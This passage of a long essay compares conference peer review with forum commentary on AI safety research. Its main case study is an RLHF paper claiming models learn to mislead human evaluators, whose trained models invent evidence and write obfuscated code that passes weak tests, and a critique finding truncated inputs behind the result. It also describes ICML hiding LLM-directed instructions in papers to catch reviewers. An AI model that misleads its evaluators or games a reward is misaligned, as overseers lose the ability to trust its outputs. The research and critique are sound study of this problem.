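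Others saw less need for a journal. One LessWrong commenter said the drafts had circulated widely before publication and that much of the discussion had been about technical disagreements. In a reply to titotal, one of the model's authors defended publishing even a flawed model, partly because others could then criticise it and build on it.

The METR study behind the starting horizon drew a similar complaint. *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review* argues that outside experts could have prevented some errors if METR had shown them its research proposal. If they had seen only the draft paper, they could still have helped METR disclose its errors and limitations better. Conference reviewers come in at this later stage, when correcting a poor design may mean repeating the study.

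The AI 2027 case is good evidence that having many early readers doesn't guarantee a thorough check. Even readers who opened the code could miss a lot. *The practical value of flawed models* describes experimenting with the simulation and distrusting the curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but not noticing the full extent of the problem. titotal brought experience with computational models and the patience to write a critique almost as long as the original write-up.

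Nobody can know whether journal or conference reviewers would have done as well. The write-up contained almost no equations, so a reviewer might have asked for the curve's formula, which would have made it easy to see how the curve could reach infinity. The mismatch between the code and its description would have been harder to catch, since NeurIPS, for example, doesn't require reviewers to look at code. A rejection also couldn't have stopped the group from putting the forecast on its own website.

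The critic cross-posted the article to LessWrong and the EA Forum, so this is also a case of forum commentary finding methodological errors. But the critique was written because the forecast became famous enough to provoke someone with the right skills. A model with the same faults and only a few hundred readers might never have received such a check.

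## The case that errors are found only by re-running the work

titotal found the faults in *AI 2027* by working through the model and its code, after hundreds of people had already read the text. Some researchers think serious errors usually come to light this way. In their view, forum readers and conference reviewers miss most of them because both groups only read, and somebody has to re-run the work.

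Zephaniah Roe, then a student at the University of Chicago, made this case in a short LessWrong post under the name zroe1. Roe wrote that colleagues were struggling to replicate results from several well-received safety papers. According to Roe, one paper with over 100 karma was "mostly false", and its statistics looked good only because of a very specific evaluation setup. Roe said some others had worse problems. Roe estimated that a junior researcher could find out in 10 to 25 hours how solid a paper was, and that a small team could check most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year.

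Roe first wrote "100 upvotes", but changed it after Oliver Habryka pointed out that this was confusing. With strong votes, ten established users could give a paper 100 karma even if none of them had checked it.

In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a replication team, Roe argued that forums don't solve the problem. People who think the field can do without peer review expect authors to update their papers in response to feedback, or expect ideas to compete in LessWrong's comments. Roe said this relies on two assumptions. The first is that other people will engage with the work closely enough to confirm it or discover its limits, which Roe called unrealistic. The second is that authors will accept valid criticism and revise. Roe thought this was often unrealistic too, and arguably unfair to someone with 50 papers, who would have to answer every critique of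 several years' research. Roe added in a footnote that peer review wasn't enough either.

Roe's team would build each experiment from scratch, exactly as the paper describes it, and see whether the same results appear. It would then look for anything odd, such as claims that fail a statistical test, effects that appear in only one family of models, or limitations in the code that the paper leaves out. These checks are good for finding implementation and methodological errors, but less useful for conceptual ones, since a team that rebuilds an experiment faithfully also copies its definitions.

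The plan was also milder than the LessWrong post. Roe now wrote that few influential papers are straightforwardly wrong, and compared looking for them to looking for haunted houses, because a team told to find bad papers will find them. More often, authors make claims that are true in some sense but incomplete. Roe expected most replications to find at most a couple of very minor issues. In that case, researchers would mainly learn from re-running the work which results they can rely on.

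### Replies to Roe

Several readers wanted to know which paper was mostly false. Roe wasn't comfortable naming it, but said there were plenty of similar examples even if this judgement turned out to be wrong. One commenter said that without examples the post was "indistinguishable from noise". That is harsh, but nobody can check an accusation against an unnamed paper, and its authors can't answer it. The post is therefore weak evidence about how common such errors are. Roe later decided generally not to criticise papers without a full replication, which is fairer to authors but leaves the original claim unsupported.

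Another commenter gave a public example from elsewhere in machine learning. A team at Apple had withdrawn an ICLR submission after a researcher exposed serious faults in its code, which passed image file paths to the model instead of the images. The sceptic replied that nobody disputed that machine learning papers often fail to replicate, and that the question was whether safety papers popular on LessWrong do.

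Some readers with experience of the field agreed with Roe. One researcher said that many safety papers weren't very replicable and a few were simply bad, but that many others "only sort of" replicate, and whether that matters depends on what the paper claimed. Another was willing to help fund replications but worried that a junior team would confuse wrong papers with papers that depend on unwritten know-how. Roe thought a paper that depends on unwritten know-how could easily turn out to be wrong. In computer security, many researchers had reported improved methods of finding bugs by feeding programs random inputs, but their results depended on the random seed and on how they counted bugs. If a result needs unwritten know-how like this, the paper probably claims too much.

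Another objection was that important results attract scrutiny anyway, as METR's graph of AI time horizons did once people started relying on it. Roe answered that waiting until then is bad practice, because other researchers may already have built on the mistake. The *AI 2027* dispute fits both positions, since titotal did critique the forecast, but only after it had spread.

The same commenter suggested that AI companies may already replicate safety research privately. A company that adopts a monitoring technique will presumably test it first, and several companies have teams that would notice if a major interpretability result failed. Roe doubted that this happens much, though neither had direct evidence. Roe added that outside researchers learn nothing from private checks. The commenter had already conceded that a company might leave a misunderstanding uncorrected to keep an advantage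 over its competitors.

Another reader asked for a quasi-important safety paper from the previous five years that had gone unquestioned for too long, where an early replication would have saved effort. Roe named a paper by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on training a model against adversarial examples to make it more reliable. Roe chose it as an uncontroversial example, because its authors had admitted in a retrospective that parts of their write-up were misleading. It is an awkward example for Roe's argument because, although a misleading result did circulate, the authors corrected it themselves, which Roe thought the field couldn't count on.

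### What the replication team has produced

Roe's team, Second Look Research, ran a fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory in the summer of 2026. According to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, the team was also looking for a full-time cofounder that spring.

One of the fellowship's replications covers a paper by Stevinson and colleagues on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong answer. They link these attacks to the way a network packs many features into overlapping directions, which makes the features interfere with one another. The fellows reproduced all three of the paper's core claims.

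The team has since written that it replicated the original results of several influential safety papers. This was sometimes difficult because the fellows came across incomplete code, settings that differed from those in the paper, and experiments whose code was never released.

So far, this record fits Roe's milder prediction better than the original complaint. The successes are somewhat more reassuring because the team looks partly for results that seem unlikely to replicate. But it also considers influence, cost and how recent a paper is, and a small sample chosen this way can't give an error rate for the field.

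The team has also proposed re-running established safety experiments whenever a company releases a major new model, which a competent undergraduate could do overnight once the code works. A commenter pointed out that newer models may recognise a well-known test and behave differently. Roe agreed and suggested private versions of the most important experiments. A different result on a new model would in any case be only weak evidence of a mistake in the original work.

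Roe prefers a central team to bounties, partly because the computing for even a minimal replication could cost thousands of dollars. The Echo Prize, which Max Niederman runs and mostly funds, offers bounties to people who replicate foundational safety results, starting with students because they are cheaper.

### A paper on misleading models

A 2025 ICLR paper shows in more detail what re-running can find. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the original model to score well with the reward model. The risk is that the model learns to produce outputs that only look right.

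Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by training them on malicious behaviour or telling them to deceive. Wen and colleagues' result was new and worrying because they used what they called "a standard RLHF pipeline".

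They used two tasks. In the first, from a dataset called QuALITY, a model gets a question about a long passage with two possible answers, and must pick one and argue for it. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). In the second, from a dataset called APPS, the model writes a program to solve a problem. The program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

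For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. The task-specific model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments about these passages. The general model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbots' replies. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

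The team then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. On each task, the evaluators saw the model's outputs for 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten to judge a program.

RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate in every setting, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair.

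| Setting | False positives before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points | What the later critics did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | Read the code |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | Repeated the training, without human evaluators |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | Read the code and checked input and output lengths |

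The abstract reports the rises of 24.1 and 18.3 points. Evaluators' comments suggested how the trained models produced these rises. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote tangled programs that were hard to read but passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try.

Wen and colleagues checked for other explanations. Most evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible people couldn't account for the result, and evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on those from before RLHF. When the team rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, its accuracy rose and it misled evaluators far less often. They took the gain in accuracy as a sign that their training code worked.

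Much of this would reassure a reader concerned about statistics. The checks covered the evaluators and the training algorithm, but not the text the models had received.

### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, not challenge it. They had thought it was a clear demonstration with a fairly realistic setup, and planned to repeat it with feedback from an AI instead of people. They describe what they found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*.

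They first ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward model. They got much the same result as Wen and colleagues, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. A replication that only compared these figures would have found no problem with the paper.

But the critics noticed that their trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of answers, whatever the question. Models from further runs did the same. The critics then tested a pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues had released, and it chose B 88.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't known about this.

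The critics looked for the cause in the code and found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. To estimate how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

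The reward model had even less information. The code gave it the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was real or an answer was correct. It could still give higher scores to arguments that sounded plausible. The model being trained usually couldn't know the answer, so it would then do best by guessing and arguing well for its guess. Wen and colleagues had presented this behaviour as an unintended result of ordinary training.

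The critics then gave both models the whole story, which meant replacing Llama 2, whose limit was 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the instructions for the reward model. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

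If the cuts were unintended, this is an implementation error, because the experiment differed from its description. A reader of the main text alone would have had little chance of finding it. Roe's method should catch this kind of error, since someone building the experiment from the paper would naturally have supplied the stories in full.

However, the critics could have found the errors without re-running anything. A few lines of public code set the length limit and left the story out of the reward model's input, and anyone who compared them with the paper could have seen the problem. One LessWrong commenter later had an AI model search the code for bugs, and it found the truncated inputs. Running the experiment helped mainly because the strange answers gave the critics a reason to look. They then needed new runs to find out how much difference the faults made.

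### How far the critique goes

The critics repeated one of three settings, and neither figure in the abstract came from it. The 24.1-point rise came from the task-specific reward model. That model was also never given the story, even during training on human judgements, so it was probably no better at recognising correct answers. But the critics inferred this from the code and did not retrain the model.

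The replicators also recruited no human evaluators. They reasoned, as Wen and colleagues had suggested, that a model must learn to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people in the same way. But the original paper's main measure covered only wrong answers. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of questions wrong, and training could have made its arguments for those answers more persuasive. The new runs are strong evidence against the claim that training made this model no better at the task, but they don't show whether its remaining mistakes became harder to spot.

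The critics' follow-up experiment raises a bigger problem. They had changed several things at once, so they restored the truncation and hid the story from the reward model again, but kept the other changes. Accuracy fell to about chance, as they expected. But reward hacking, which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return.

So missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain why the original model's accuracy fell as its reward rose. Something in the new model or the new instructions was enough to prevent the drop in accuracy. The new instructions told the reward model to distrust any quotation that didn't match the story word for word, which may have prevented the drop by making invented evidence less rewarding. The critics didn't test the changes separately. Each run took eight high-end processors about three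 days, and they could do only one run at a time.

The critics argued that the paper's result was fragile whichever change was responsible, since it disappeared with a newer model or slightly more realistic instructions. This is a good argument, but it is different from blaming the truncation. Yet they wrote in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the cut stories and the reward model's missing text. Their follow-up experiment contradicts this, but the sentence appears in both the LessWrong and ICLR versions of the critique. One LessWrong commenter who praised the work said the labels on the experiments were confusing.

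Wen and colleagues described reward hacking more loosely, as a large gain in reward without a matching gain in correctness. By that definition, a run in which reward rises while accuracy stays near chance could still count as reward hacking.

The critics may also have overstated how little the original model could learn. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened story settled the answer unambiguously, but a partial story can make one answer more likely without settling it. Wen and colleagues reported that accuracy on the reading task improved when they rewarded correct answers directly. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could improve somewhat without seeing the rest of each story.

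The critique weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result also has weaknesses that readers could find in the paper itself. It rests on ten evaluators, and the test of whether they made more mistakes after RLHF gave a *p*-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The reward was a rule the researchers designed, not a model of human ratings, so calling this a standard RLHF pipeline was already questionable.

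### The authors' reply

The critics discussed their findings with the paper's authors but couldn't agree on what the findings meant, so the LessWrong post includes a reply from the authors. The authors did not dispute the truncation or the missing story. They said that flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to see what happens when supervision is poor. They considered the deception unintended, even though the reward was easy to exploit, because they had never prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or directly rewarded it for deception.

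They also defended the setup as realistic, since truncation is common in popular training software. The leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, but many others can't. They had kept the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The argument about intention has some force. A developer could train a model with a poor reward, want only correct answers, and still end up with a misleading model. The authors also accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

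The defence that the setup is realistic is weaker. According to the paper, people working without a time limit made the human judgements behind the task-specific reward model, which doesn't fit well with the explanation about hurried evaluators. The critics added that judges in that earlier study had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. Some developers may well truncate their training data, but if the model usually can't find the answer, the setup is a poor test of whether RLHF teaches models to mislead when they could have been right.

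The authors called their study a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. A LessWrong commenter objected that the paper had presented its setup as natural, in contrast to such studies, and gave examples of later papers that had cited it as a natural case of misalignment. The commenter was right about this. If the truncation was deliberate, the authors should have described it and made a narrower claim. The fault would then be more a conceptual error than an implementation error, because the conclusion was too broad for the experiment.

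### What reviewers could have seen

The critics found no mention of the truncation or the hidden story in the paper. An appendix of the preprint contains one clue, a table of training data that lists the reward model's inputs as the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument. A careful reviewer might have asked why the story was missing. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the model that writes the answers, which did receive part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

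If reviewers raised any such question, it had no visible effect on the paper's main claims. Wen and colleagues (2025) still describe a standard RLHF pipeline and give the same two figures in the abstract published by ICLR.

The preprint came out in September 2024. The critics first contacted one of its authors late that year with early results. ICLR discusses submissions in the autumn before each conference, so the paper may still have been under review. ICLR published the paper in 2025, and the critics wrote again in June with further results. They posted the critique on LessWrong towards the end of the year and attributed the delay partly to a tight computing budget.

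In 2026 a version appeared in the blog post track of ICLR, the same conference as the original paper. It omits the authors' reply, though the critics still summarise their main defence, that the flaws in the reward models were a deliberate and realistic part of the design. Readers relying on public sources had to wait more than a year after the preprint to learn that the model had been answering questions about stories it mostly hadn't seen.

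## Speed, expertise, anonymity and incentives compared

### Speed

Forums probably produce a first objection faster than conference review does, as people usually assume, but they have no clear lead in producing a fully worked-out refutation. Readers waited a year or more for the critique of the RLHF paper, and a conference could have reviewed the paper twice in that time.

Conference authors see their first reviews after about seven to eleven weeks. NeurIPS closed submissions for its 2026 meeting on 6 May and scheduled reviews for 22 July, 77 days later, and decisions for 24 September, 141 days after the deadline. For its 2026 conference, ICLR planned to release reviews 48 days after the deadline and decisions after 120 days. ICML closed submissions on 28 January 2026 and gave authors its decisions 92 days later. Their reviews arrived after 55 days, according to AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*,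 an outside listing of the conference's dates.

Seb Farquhar listed slowness first among the faults of peer-reviewed venues, saying that a turnaround of about four months counts as good. ICML now takes about three months. ICLR has shortened its timetable for the 2027 conference to 41 days for the reviews and 82 for the decision.

These counts start at the deadline, though. The three conferences close submissions in late January, early May and late September, so a team that finishes a paper on a random day waits about two months on average for the next deadline. The conferences reject most submissions, and the authors then have to start again elsewhere. Other readers wait longer than the authors to see the reviews, because NeurIPS and ICML publish them only after the decision.

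A forum reader can object within minutes of a post going up, but it is hard to say how long a substantive objection usually takes. *lesswrong 260509*, a dataset of public LessWrong posts and comments up to May 2026, includes the time of each one, so someone could calculate the usual delay, but it isn't in the dataset's summary statistics. Measuring the delay to the first comment of any kind would make the forum look faster at producing substantive objections than it is. Half of LessWrong comments are no longer than about 60 words, and a comment that short can raise a doubt but will seldom settle it.

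Detailed refutations take much longer. titotal's critique of *AI 2027* came about eleven weeks after the forecast, and NeurIPS authors waited just as long for their reviews in 2026. The critics of the RLHF paper took over a year.

Conference reviewers rarely have time for this kind of work. ICML's reviews were due on 12 March, six weeks after the submission deadline, and the organisers needed part of that time to assign papers. A reviewer with several papers to read could hardly have repeated the RLHF experiments. So conference reviewers also produce mostly first objections, which arrive later than forum comments but are longer and come several at a time.

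Conferences get authors to answer sooner than forums do. ICML authors had six days to respond to their reviews in 2026, and the NeurIPS discussion lasted a week. A forum author never has to answer an objection. The LessWrong Review gives readers another chance to press it, but only after a year or more. One participant in the LessWrong discussion about reviewing alignment posts thought reviews of a work's details were probably more useful soon after publication than two years later.

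### Expertise

Khuong and colleagues report that NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and had 20,518 reviewers, or roughly one per paper. It also had 1,663 area chairs, who oversaw about 13 papers each. ICML had fewer reviewers per paper in 2026. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) count 24,661 submissions, almost four times as many as in 2023, and 17,886 reviewers. In the main track, each paper received nearly four reviews and the average reviewer wrote about five. The load was a little lighter at ICLR, which reported that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, or about four each.

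Many of these reviewers are early in their careers. In Kim and colleagues' survey of ICML reviewers and area chairs, 37% of those who gave their position were doctoral students and 33% were faculty. A doctoral student who trains models every day may notice a suspicious experimental setup sooner than a professor would, but junior reviewers have had less time to read widely in a specialised field such as alignment.

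Farquhar blamed poor reviews on the shortage of alignment experts and wrote that these reviews "complain about things which are distractions". He gave no figures, and the conferences don't publish how many of their reviewers know the field.

Another item on his list helps to explain the shortage. Many alignment researchers have never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept. He said that learning this takes up much of the first year or two of a doctorate. These researchers have bad experiences when they submit, and stop submitting. Conferences recruit many reviewers from their authors, so researchers who don't submit are less likely to review. The software that matches papers to reviewers can't make up for this, since it can only choose the closest match in the reviewer pool.

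Dishonest reviewers can also manipulate the matching of reviewers to papers. Khuong and colleagues describe an AI-assisted attack in which a reviewer alters their profile to resemble a target paper. The attack had a 58% chance of moving a reviewer from 1,001st place into the top three in the ranking for that paper. OpenReview has since adopted defences against it. In a separate fraud, people created 94 fake reviewer profiles using verified email addresses from several reputable universities. They aimed to review their own or their friends' papers, and such reviewers won't look for errors.

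#### How forum attention falls

The forums have a much smaller pool of critics. According to a reply to the LessWrong question *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, the site had about 40,000 logged-out and 4,000 logged-in visitors a week in 2024. Only about 400 people commented each week, across all subjects.

Forum comments are spread very unevenly. The 45,933 posts in *lesswrong 260509* have an average of 19.7 comments, but the median is four, and 26.3% of posts have none. The longest thread has 2,001. A few people also write a disproportionate share of the comments. More than 22,000 accounts have commented, but the five most prolific wrote about 58,000 of the 906,338 comments, or 6%.

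These figures cover all of LessWrong since it began, including event announcements and essays on every topic, so alignment research may do better or worse. Individual days show the same pattern. On 31 December 2025, an update to the AI Futures timelines model and a small interpretability study called *What drives LLM bail?* were posted within 75 minutes of each other. A later listing on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, showed 34 comments on the update and none on the study.

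A high score doesn't guarantee that a forum post was scrutinized. Among the most upvoted posts of 2026 on GreaterWrong, *Here's to the Polypropylene Makers* had 551 points and 19 comments, while *Less Dead* had 550 points and 139 comments.

The median forum post gets about as many comments (four) as an ICML paper gets reviews (nearly four). But an ICML review averages around 3,500 characters, or more than 500 words, and some of the comments under a post are the author's own replies. ICML also gives an obscure paper about as many reviews as a famous one. Forums do better for the few posts that attract dozens of readers with relevant knowledge, and those are often the posts where an undetected error would mislead the most people.

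### Anonymity

Anonymity lets a reviewer criticise a powerful researcher's paper without fear of losing a job or a collaboration. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, who are planning the alignment journal, think confidential review makes conversation more honest and protects reviewers, especially junior ones, from reprisals. They also acknowledge that it lets people write lazy or poor reviews without consequences and prevents readers from examining disputes for themselves.

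*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that about 35% of survey respondents feared that someone could identify them if a conference published their reviews, while about 45% did not. Junior researchers were no more afraid than senior ones. This suggests that senior reviewers value anonymity too, but it is compatible with the argument that anonymity protects juniors, who may have more to lose if they are identified.

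Conference reviewers are anonymous to authors and the public, though area chairs and organisers can see who wrote each review. ICLR removes reviewers from its pool if area chairs repeatedly flag their reviews as poor. But a reader who sees a confident two-line review on OpenReview cannot check whether its writer is usually right.

Forum critics write under real names or pseudonyms. Many pseudonyms are stable, so a critic such as titotal can build up a record that readers can judge. Critics can also see who wrote a post, which may make them more lenient. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which reviewers favoured authors with strong reputations when they could see the names. Some of that evidence comes from trials on only a few hundred papers, and it concerns formal reviewers. If forum critics behave the same way, a well-known author's mistake is more likely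 to survive on a forum than in double-blind review.

Public criticism can also be risky for the critic, as Zephaniah Roe's reluctance to name a paper suggests. Another researcher in the same discussion mentioned someone "notorious" for low-quality papers that get a lot of attention, also without naming them. A conference reviewer could have reported a finding like Roe's to the authors and the area chair in an unsigned review, but only if assigned that paper, and conferences don't assign reviewers to papers that are already published.

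Besides fear of a bad reaction, the work involved deters people from giving public feedback. Rohin Shah thought public feedback might take him ten times as much work as private feedback, and even under a pseudonym he would still have had to explain himself to a mixed audience. A conference reviewer avoids most of that explaining by writing for a handful of people who have read the paper.

#### The OpenReview leak

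A breach at OpenReview in late 2025 exposed the names of anonymous reviewers. ICLR learned of the fault on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then, someone had collected the names of authors, reviewers and other participants for over 10,000 ICLR submissions, 45% of the total, and the data was circulating online. ICLR had reports that people might have known of the fault since 11 November, the day authors received their reviews.

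Some people used the names at once. ICLR's organisers heard of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders were harassing, intimidating and offering bribes to reviewers. Reviewers felt pressure to change their scores, so the organisers reversed every change made during the discussion, including those reviewers had made for good reasons. They considered starting again with new reviewers but decided the extra work would be unreasonable. The newly assigned area chairs could still read the discussion, and the organisers put them in groups of three to consult one another on difficult papers.

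ICLR later reported that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in previous years, and took this as a sign that its response had worked. This is reassuring about the overall pattern, but it can't show whether an area chair missed an error that a reviewer would have pressed in the second half of the discussion.

The leak did less harm at other venues. ACL Rolling Review handles peer review for language-processing conferences, and its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) described the effect on that reviewing as very minor because reviewers had already finished nearly all their reviews. NeurIPS had announced its 2025 decisions well before the leak, but its *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* still warned that using or sharing the leaked names would violate the conference's rules.

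People may be able to identify anonymous reviewers without any breach. *ECHO* (2026) presents a way to link an anonymous review to the reviewer's own submission, using only documents that venues routinely release. The test data comes from 11 journals on the F1000 platform, where reviewers sign their reviews, so the results may not carry over to machine learning conferences. But the risk is greater at a conference that publishes its reviews and requires authors to review.

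### Incentives

Careful feedback takes effort, and Farquhar expected people to give too little of it. Conferences deal with this by making review a duty. ICML requires qualified authors to serve as unpaid "reciprocal reviewers" and can reject the papers of those who break the rules. It also gives the best quarter of reviewers a Gold award and the next quarter a Silver one. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 72% of the reviewers had also submitted a paper to the conference.

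Neither the penalties nor the awards depend directly on finding errors. An area chair who rates a review usually doesn't know what the reviewer missed, and may mistake length for care. In a 2022 experiment that Khuong and colleagues describe, researchers padded reviews with material that added nothing, such as a copy of the paper's abstract. On a seven-point scale, evaluators rated the padded versions 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73.

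#### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML's 2026 experiment, which compared two policies on reviewers' use of large language models (LLMs), shows how far conference rules can change what reviewers do. The conservative policy banned LLMs. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing. Reviewers still had to judge the paper themselves, and could not ask a model to list the paper's weaknesses or draft the review.

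Authors insisted on the conservative policy for 7,041 main-track papers. Kim and colleagues switched a random tenth of the other 16,877 to the conservative policy, then compared those 1,686 papers with the 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy. In a second comparison, they randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either, and looked at 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups.

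The policy made almost no difference to the outcome:

- ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers switched to the conservative policy and 26.5% of the others.
- The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of six.
- Reviewers' average confidence was 3.57 and 3.55 out of five.

Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length halved that difference. The second comparison showed no difference in quality.

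Many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of those under the conservative policy said they had used an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. These rates are uncertain, since only about 7% of reviewers answered and the organisers had excluded anyone they had already caught. However, results from a program that detects machine-written text also suggested widespread rule-breaking, with only 52% of reviews of conservative-policy papers classed as entirely human-written. The figure for permissive-policy papers was 37%.

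The organisers had tried to enforce the ban by hiding instructions in each conservative-policy paper for LLMs to include two particular phrases in their output. This caught 398 reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected 497 of their submissions. But the test flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, so most people who broke it probably went unnoticed. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline LLM use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about the limits.

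The near-zero effect on scores is only indirect evidence about error-catching. If the permitted LLM help had led reviewers to find many more serious faults, their scores should have fallen, but they didn't. However, the researchers measured scores and area chairs' impressions and did not check whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct. Many reviewers also disobeyed the policies being compared, which would tend to shrink any effect. About 41% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the rules neither allowed nor forbade.

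#### Karma, reputation and bounties

Forum readers have no duty to comment, but those who do can earn karma and a public reputation, which an anonymous conference reviewer can't build. Both rewards depend on what other readers notice and like. A critique of a famous forecast will find plenty of readers, while a weekend spent confirming an obscure result may get a few votes and no replies.

Early reactions might also distort the votes. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern informally tested whether the first comment on a LessWrong article influenced the article's karma. The effect looked medium to large, but Gwern warned that the data didn't fit the statistical assumptions and that there might be no effect.

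Payment can get people to check work that they would not check for karma alone. After Roe's complaint about safety papers, one reader offered $250 for a good-faith replication attempt and another $250 if a third party agreed that the result did not hold. Another reader said they would probably give at least $100,000 that year to an organisation that replicated important papers. Roe thought there was an 85% chance of taking up the smaller offer over the winter break. That offer paid twice as much for a failed replication as for a successful one, so requiring an independent judge was a sensible protection against bias. The Echo Prize also offers bounties, but such payments remain rare, and most forum critics are unpaid.

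| | Conference review | Forum commentary |
|---|---|---|
| First objection | 48 to 77 days after the deadline for the 2026 conferences | Possible within minutes, but a quarter of LessWrong posts have no comments |
| Worked-out refutation | Reviewers rarely have time | About 11 weeks for *AI 2027*, over a year for the RLHF paper |
| Authors' reply | Due within days or weeks, with acceptance at stake | Optional, with no deadline |
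| Who reads the work | Usually three or four assigned reviewers, who may not know alignment | Anyone interested, with most attention going to a few posts |
| Typical length | More than 500 words per review at ICML | About 60 words per comment |
| Names | Reviewers hidden from authors and the public, authors partly hidden from reviewers | Authors known, critics named or pseudonymous |
| Rewards for critics | Awards for good reviews | Karma, reputation and an occasional bounty |
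| Penalties for critics | Removal from the reviewer pool, or rejection of their own papers | Downvotes and strained relationships |

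## How many errors conference reviewers miss

Nobody can calculate what share of errors reviewers miss without knowing how many errors the papers contained. Researchers working with a medical journal therefore planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers reported. Nobody seems to have run such a trial with human reviewers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, so the evidence about these conferences comes mainly from people who searched accepted papers for errors.

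### Planted errors at a medical journal

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The reviewers returned 221 reports. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses.

The trial also tested anonymity by randomly assigning which reviewers would see the authors' names and which would have to sign their reports. Reviewers found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses, depending on the group, and the differences were not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives no evidence that having to sign a criticism, as forum critics do, changes how many errors reviewers find.

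The count may understate how many errors reviewers noticed. One of the reviewers recalled in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper probably unpublishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. Once reviewers have found good grounds for rejecting a paper, they have little reason to look for more errors.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received the same three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training some reviewers after the first paper made little difference. Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, similarly concludes that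 training may slightly improve error detection.

Reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with under 40% of those who would have let the paper through.

These figures describe single reviewers, whereas a conference paper usually gets three or four. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing any given error, whatever the others notice. Four reviewers would then all miss it only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and between them they would find about 6.8 of nine errors. But some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose instead that each reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing three of the errors and a 5% chance of noticing each of the other six. The average reviewer still finds 2.7 errors, but the number that four reviewers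 find between them falls to:

3 × (1 − 0.2⁴) + 6 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 4.1

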